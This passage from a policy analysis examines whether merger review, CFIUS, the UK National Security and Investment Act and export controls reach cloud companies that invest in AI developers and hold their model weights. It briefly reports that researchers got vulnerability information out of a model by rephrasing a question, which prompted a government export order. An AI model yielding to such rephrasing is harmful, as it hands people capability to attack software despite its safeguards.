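The European Commission also decided not to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because the deal did not meet its definition of a takeover (Fortune, 2024). EU law requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's material influence.

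The European Commission, like the CMA, regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. But Inflection's European business was too small to meet the usual EU thresholds, so the Commission was relying on requests from seven member states to review the deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in an unrelated case that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the case.

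Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had earlier reached much the same result as the CMA on OpenAI. In 2023 it concluded that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given Microsoft the kind of influence that German merger law covers, but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time for the authority to review the deal. It warned that it might review any later increase in Microsoft's influence. In 2024 it decided that the Inflection deal was also a merger, but that it could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

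### The UK cloud inquiry

The CMA can act against the cloud companies without proving that they control an AI developer. In a separate inquiry into the UK cloud market, it provisionally found in January 2025 that Microsoft, AWS and Google had strong positions in AI computing. The CMA noted in its OpenAI decision that the inquiry had also found that partnerships with developers could affect competition there. Access to leading AI models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another.

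In its final decision in July 2025, the inquiry group concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for how they behave.

Much of the inquiry was about what makes it hard for customers to switch cloud providers, including the fees providers charge for moving data out. These fees barely matter for model weights, because moving a 1-terabyte model out costs less than $100 at a typical list price of less than 10 cents a gigabyte. A developer is more likely to stay because suitable chips are scarce elsewhere, its software is written for its current host's chips, or its contract makes it pay for the host's machines even after it leaves.

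Rules on the use of information could be more useful. The law on strategic market status lets the CMA forbid a company from using data unfairly. The CMA could conceivably use this power to stop a cloud company from improving its own models with what it learns from hosting a developer, whether or not the cloud company owns shares in that developer. Like an information barrier, such a rule would be hard to enforce.

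## Whether national-security review reaches custody

Many governments can review investments for national-security risks. The US reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It cannot review Amazon's stake in Anthropic or Microsoft's in OpenAI, because both investors are American. The UK's law applies to investors of any nationality, and to assets as well as companies, so it comes closer to covering a host that holds a developer's weights.

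### Why American investors are outside CFIUS's reach

CFIUS has jurisdiction only where a "foreign person" is involved. The regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, define this as a foreign citizen, government or company, or any company that one of them controls. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD are US companies, and none of their many foreign shareholders controls them. Their overseas subsidiaries generally don't count as foreign persons either, provided they can show that Americans ultimately own most of their equity.

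The nationality of a host's staff does not affect whether national-security review treats the host as foreign. Microsoft still counted as an American company when engineers in China helped maintain its government cloud.

A foreign investor can gain control with a small stake. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. In one of the regulations' examples, an investor with 7 percent of the voting shares has control because it can terminate the company's significant contracts. If a foreign shareholder gained similar rights over a US host, the host would become a foreign person.

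CFIUS can also review a foreign takeover of a host. If a foreign company bought TensorWave, for example, it would gain custody of the OpenAI weights on TensorWave's machines. Buying an empty data centre would be different. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives the example of an empty warehouse, which is not a business because it comes without staff, customers or intellectual property. Separate rules on real estate might still apply.

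### The test for smaller foreign investments

In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's powers to some investments that fall short of control. The US company must work with critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to the company's "material nonpublic technical information"
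- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in certain decisions, such as how to use critical technologies or keep personal data safe

The regulations set no minimum stake, and one of their examples involves an investor with 4 percent. The investor doesn't need voting rights either, because the regulations define an investment as any purchase of equity, including instruments that may later become equity. Non-voting shares and convertible loans apparently keep Amazon's investment out of US merger notification, but those instruments alone would not put a foreign investor outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

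Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK can be exempt from this test if they meet conditions on their ownership and management. An exempt British cloud company could therefore buy a small stake in Anthropic and host Claude, and CFIUS would have jurisdiction only if the deal gave the company control of Anthropic.

### Whether weights count as technical information

For an AI developer, technical information counts mainly if it is secret and necessary to develop or produce a critical technology. The regulations define critical technologies largely using US export-control lists, and CFIUS tells companies to give the export classification of any they have. Weights therefore don't qualify just because they are valuable or dangerous.

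Claude's weights would almost certainly qualify if the Commerce Department put them on its control list for a reason CFIUS recognises. The department listed the weights of some models in January 2025, but announced four months later that it was withdrawing the rule. Without a listing, CFIUS might be unable to treat Claude's weights as technical information even if a foreign investor had readable copies. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) leaves the question to the facts of each case.

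CFIUS might also have jurisdiction because developers hold personal data. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably have health information about more than a million people, which can be enough to qualify. A foreign investor with a board seat, or a role in deciding how to protect that data, would then meet the test even without access to the weights. CFIUS could therefore start reviewing a foreign host because of its customer's chat records and only then consider the weights.

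### Whether a hosting contract counts as access

Suppose a foreign cloud company owns 5 percent of a US developer and hosts the developer's models under a separate contract. The regulations cover an investment that "affords" access. The cloud company could argue that its shares don't provide access, because it has the weights through running the machines and would still have them if it sold every share.

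CFIUS would have several arguments for reviewing an investor's custody of model weights. The Treasury Department explained in 2020 that jurisdiction begins once an investor has a right of access, whether or not it uses that right, so a promise not to use it would not prevent review. The regulations also cover later changes in an investor's rights. In one example, a company lets an existing 10 percent shareholder appoint a director, and CFIUS can review the change even though the shareholder buys no more shares. A hosting contract that follows an investment might count as a similar change. CFIUS can also review arrangements designed to evade its powers, such as a single deal that the parties split into two contracts to avoid review.

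CFIUS's argument is probably strongest when the two sides negotiate the shares and the hosting together, as in a compute-for-equity deal. It is weakest when a long-standing host later buys a few shares, because the purchase gives the host no new access. CFIUS suggests that companies mention any existing supplier or customer relationship when they file. It keeps its cases confidential, and no public decision appears to settle whether hosting counts.

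A host that holds only an encrypted file could argue that it has no access to the information inside. The Treasury Department considered a similar argument about anonymised personal data and decided that an acquirer's ability to re-identify people was relevant to the risk. On that reasoning, the host's argument would be weaker if the host could obtain the key by forging an attestation.

The regulations deal more directly with an investor's influence over storage. They list the storage and protection of critical technologies among a company's significant decisions, and they count an investor as having a role in those decisions even if it only gives advice. If weights were a critical technology, a foreign investor that advised a developer on where to store them might meet the test more clearly than one that stored them itself.

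### A foreign host without shares

CFIUS generally can't review a hosting contract if the host buys no equity. The regulations distinguish acquiring technology from acquiring a business. In their examples, a foreign company does not acquire a US business by buying only a US company's proprietary software, or by obtaining a licence to build armoured personnel carriers with American technology. By the same reasoning, a foreign company's outright purchase of a copy of Claude's weights would not be a takeover that CFIUS could review.

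Congress considered covering some of these transfers but decided against it. The original version of the 2018 law would have applied when a US critical technology company passed both intellectual property and related support to a foreign person through "any type of arrangement". According to Mondaq's *Revised CFIUS Bill Receives Unanimous Approval in House and Senate Committees*, General Electric and IBM were among the companies that objected, and both committees removed the provision. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that concern about the provision led Congress to order new export controls on emerging technologies instead.

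The abandoned provision would not have covered every foreign host, because it exempted ordinary customer relationships, and a developer that only rents computers is the host's customer. The provision would have been a much better fit for a foreign company with a licence like Microsoft's, which included OpenAI's know-how as well as its models.

### The UK's rules on companies

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act) lets ministers review, change or block deals that may endanger national security. Ashurst's *Quickguide UK national security and investment control regime* notes that the Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. It also applies to foreign companies that operate in the UK or sell to people there, so Amazon's investment in Anthropic is within its geographical range.

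A buyer gains control of a company, for the purposes of the Act, in any of these ways:

- its share of the company's shares or votes rises above 25 percent, rises above 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent
- it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution
- it gains the ability to influence the company's policy materially, if it did not already have that ability

Non-voting shares count towards the share thresholds, which are based on nominal value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would stay below 25 percent even if all its loans converted, unless the classes of stock have unusual nominal values. Microsoft has about 27 percent of OpenAI, but it is unclear whether its stake crossed a threshold in the 2025 restructuring, because Microsoft already had a large claim on the earlier company's profits.

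A contract can give material influence over a company, because the Act covers rights "in relation to" a company as well as shares in it. On the CMA's reasoning about Mistral, an exclusive hosting contract could give the host such influence.

A buyer must get government approval before crossing a share or voting threshold in a company that does certain sensitive work in the UK, including AI. Notifying the government is voluntary if the buyer gains only material influence over a company or acquires an asset. Ministers can intervene in these deals for up to five years, but must do so within six months of learning about them.

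### Weights as an asset

The NSI Act also covers "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. Its examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Weights are not among the examples, but they would almost certainly qualify as valuable information. The weights must also have a link to the UK, and those behind Claude and ChatGPT do because people there use both products.

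A company gains control of an asset if it acquires a right or interest relating to the asset that lets it use the asset or control how others use it. Use includes altering or destroying the asset. This definition is much closer to custody than anything in the CFIUS regulations, but it is uncertain how far it extends to hosts.

| Position | Control of the weights under the NSI Act? |
|---|---|
| Licence to run and modify them, such as Microsoft's | Very likely |
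| Right to sell access, such as Amazon's and Google's | Probable, because selling a model's answers exploits it commercially |
| Hosting only, such as Oracle's | Uncertain |
| Secret copying by a host | No, because the host acquires no right by stealing |

Whether plain hosting counts as control depends on the meaning of "able". A hosting contract gives Oracle the right to keep OpenAI's weights on its machines, so Oracle is physically able to alter or destroy them, which is control on a literal reading. But that reading would also cover almost any company that stores valuable files for a customer, which Parliament is unlikely to have intended. A court might well decide that "able" means "entitled", in which case an ordinary host would not have control.

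In one published case, the UK government used the NSI Act to block a licence, although the deal involved no purchase of shares. The University of Manchester had agreed to license a vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which would have been allowed to develop, make and sell products with it. The business department, then called BEIS, blocked the deal in July 2022 (BEIS, *Publication of notice of final order*, 2022). It was the first deal blocked under the Act, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). The parties had notified the government voluntarily.

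The case supports treating Microsoft's licence as control of an asset, but it offers little guidance on hosting, because the Chinese company wanted to use the technology itself. The government also thought that buyer was risky. According to the Cabinet Office's statement on the Act, ministers consider the risks posed by the acquirer, the target and the degree of control. Ministers would probably worry less about an American cloud company, even though the Act covers it.

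### Changes in 2026

In March 2026 the UK government announced changes to the list of sensitive work that requires notification. The *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) narrows the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, so a company that only uses a model licensed from someone else will generally not be covered. Ministers planned to bring the regulations to Parliament later that year.

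The government had also proposed adding all third-party data centres and certain cloud companies, which is more relevant to custody. A buyer seeking more than 25 percent of a British data-centre company would need approval, and officials could ask whose model weights the company stored, but a developer that only signed a hosting contract with the same company would not have to notify anyone.

Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* reports that the government expects fewer notifications about AI and more about data infrastructure. The government also rejected a parliamentary committee's suggestion of a fast track for investors from allied countries. In the US, by contrast, the Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program in 2026 to simplify filings for some foreign investors that often deal with CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service's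 *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The program would change how investors file but would not give CFIUS power over hosting contracts.

In the EU, national governments decide whether to block investments. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on revised rules that require every member country to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive areas, including AI. Amazon and Microsoft count as foreign investors, so the rules could apply if either bought a large stake in Mistral. A hosting contract alone is not an investment, so the rules would not cover it.

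### Four hypothetical cases

The table assumes a US developer that sells its models in the UK.

| Investor or host | CFIUS | NSI Act |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company that invests and hosts | No jurisdiction, because there is no foreign person | Applies if the investor crosses 25 percent or gains material influence. A licence to the weights very likely counts too. **Uncertain:** whether hosting alone is control of an asset |
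| Foreign fund with a small stake and no access, board rights or role in decisions | No jurisdiction | Does not apply below 25 percent without influence |
| Foreign cloud company that invests and hosts | Jurisdiction if it gains control or a board seat. **Uncertain:** whether weights are technical information, and whether the investment "affords" the access. Some investors from four allied countries are exempt unless they gain control | Same as for the US cloud company, though ministers may see more risk |
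| Foreign host with no shares | Generally no jurisdiction, unless the arrangement is a disguised investment | An exclusive host may have material influence. **Uncertain:** whether hosting alone is control of an asset |

The foreign fund is the easiest case to assess. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and nothing public suggests it gained access to the weights. Foreign investors can also invest through an American fund. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* lists conditions under which a foreign partner can sit on such a fund's advisory board without bringing the investment under CFIUS.

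A foreign company that hosts the weights but owns no shares in the developer is more troubling. It could have a full copy of the weights, and its government could order it to hand them over. Yet CFIUS would probably have less power over it than over a foreign shareholder with a 4 percent stake and a board observer seat.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls fit this problem better because they restrict where technology goes and who receives it, regardless of ownership. If weights are on the control list, a developer or host may need a licence to copy them to a data centre abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country.

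The Commerce Department first applied export controls to model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters would have needed a licence for almost every country, with an exception for companies based in the US and 18 allied countries. Under the rule, Amazon could have moved Claude's weights to its own data centre in Japan fairly easily, but the developer would have needed a licence to send them to a Chinese host, and the department would almost certainly have refused it.

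In May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This removed the main control on where a US developer could store its weights. It also weakened CFIUS's access test, which depends on the same control lists.

In June 2026, the government again used export controls on an AI developer, this time through a letter instead of a general rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived on 12 June and ordered the company to block access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports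 that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that someone could use to find software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

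Amazon apparently had a part in this. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon told the White House. Some reports suggest it told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, although it also sells competing models. The researchers reportedly tested the model after its release, so they didn't need Amazon's shares or its custody of the weights.

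The order concerned use of the models more than custody. Anthropic did not mention recalling copies from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the weights presumably stayed on those companies' machines throughout. The government has not published the letter, so it is hard to tell whether "access" included access to the weights. If it did, the hosts would have had to keep foreign technicians away from the machines holding them, which would be difficult in a data centre in Tokyo or Dublin.

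Even a strict export rule would do little to restrain a domestic host. If an American executive at Amazon told American engineers to copy Claude's weights inside a building in Indiana, the copying might be theft, but it would not be an export, because nothing would leave the country and no foreigner would receive anything.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Foreign investment and foreign hosting are more closely linked in the Gulf states than in any other current example. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the computers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found, owns shares in OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX.

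Under this arrangement, the American companies would have day-to-day custody of any weights in Abu Dhabi. But G42 would have the building, and the Emirati government has legal and physical power over everyone inside it. The government would have the same power over the site even if MGX sold all its shares.

CFIUS could have reviewed MGX's purchase if it gave MGX access to technical information or a seat on OpenAI's board. It cannot review G42's decision to build a data centre in its own country. The Commerce Department has more power over the project, because Nvidia needs export licences for the chips. In November 2025 the department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

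Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, comes even closer to combining the two roles. In November 2025 it agreed with xAI to develop a data centre of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, and in February 2026 it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. If Humain runs the site, it will be a foreign investor with custody of Grok's weights, much like the foreign cloud company in the table. SpaceX now owns xAI, so Humain presumably holds a very small stake in SpaceX.

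Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS reviewed these investments. It sometimes acts against Gulf investors with minority stakes, and in 2023 it reportedly made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its shares in Rain, a US designer of AI chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished between shares and custody in a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025. He was willing, despite misgivings, to take money from Gulf investors, but still opposed building large training clusters in the region because they could give authoritarian governments power over the supply of AI. The distinction is sensible because a government can seize a data centre in its territory, whereas a shareholder with no access can be bought out or ignored.

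### Domestic hosts and their own government

There are good reasons to leave domestic hosts out of foreign-investment law. That law is meant for owners who may answer to another government, and Amazon is subject to American courts and prosecutors. Governments would also struggle to review every large cloud contract, and most pose no risk to national security.

An American host can address concerns about a foreign owner. When CFIUS was worried about TikTok's Chinese ownership, TikTok offered to store American users' data with Oracle and let Oracle inspect its source code. Both sides treated Oracle's custody as a safeguard, although the negotiations failed to settle the matter.

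A domestic host does not protect a developer from the host's own government, however. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US cloud company served with a valid warrant must hand over customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. A court can forbid the company to tell the customer. Prosecutors have used such warrants mainly for emails and similar records, and it is unclear whether one could cover a commercial model's weights. The host would at least have to be able to read the weights, so it would help protect them if only the developer held the encryption keys.

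The Defense Production Act might give the government another way to reach the weights. One part of the law gives CFIUS its powers, and another lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Lawyers could argue about whether the second power covers running a copy of Claude for the Pentagon against Anthropic's wishes. If it does, the government could send its order to a host that already has the weights, chips and software.

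These powers can be legitimate. Many people would want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model or investigate a crime, and Anthropic supports a legal process for blocking unsafe releases. But investment review doesn't protect against misuse of these powers, because the state acquires nothing. These powers also explain why a British or French developer might see an American host much as Americans see a Chinese one.

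### Proposals

Reviving the provision that Congress dropped in 2018 would come closest to a direct fix. If Congress removed the exemption for ordinary customers, CFIUS could review a foreign company that received a US developer's weights and technical support, even if the company bought no shares. Companies would probably object as they did then, because CFIUS would have to examine many routine contracts. A version limited to the most capable models would be more practical.

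Other proposals rely on export controls. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to control exports of AI systems. It passed committee but did not become law. With that authority, the department could restore a rule on weights. Such a rule would cover foreign hosts directly and might also bring weights within CFIUS's access test. The 10^26 threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

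The UK's planned rules on data centres would cover a different event, the sale of a host. Ministers could complement those rules by publishing an explanation of when hosting amounts to control of an asset. They could do this without changing the Act, and companies would not have to guess.

None of these proposals would restrain an American host with American staff. Restraining one would require security rules for anyone who stores very capable models, whatever their nationality. The withdrawn January 2025 rule did something similar for data centres abroad by making approval for large chip shipments depend partly on physical and computer security. RAND's security levels could supply a standard for domestic sites too. Governments would have to inspect hosts to enforce that standard, and inspectors with access to the machines could take the weights themselves.
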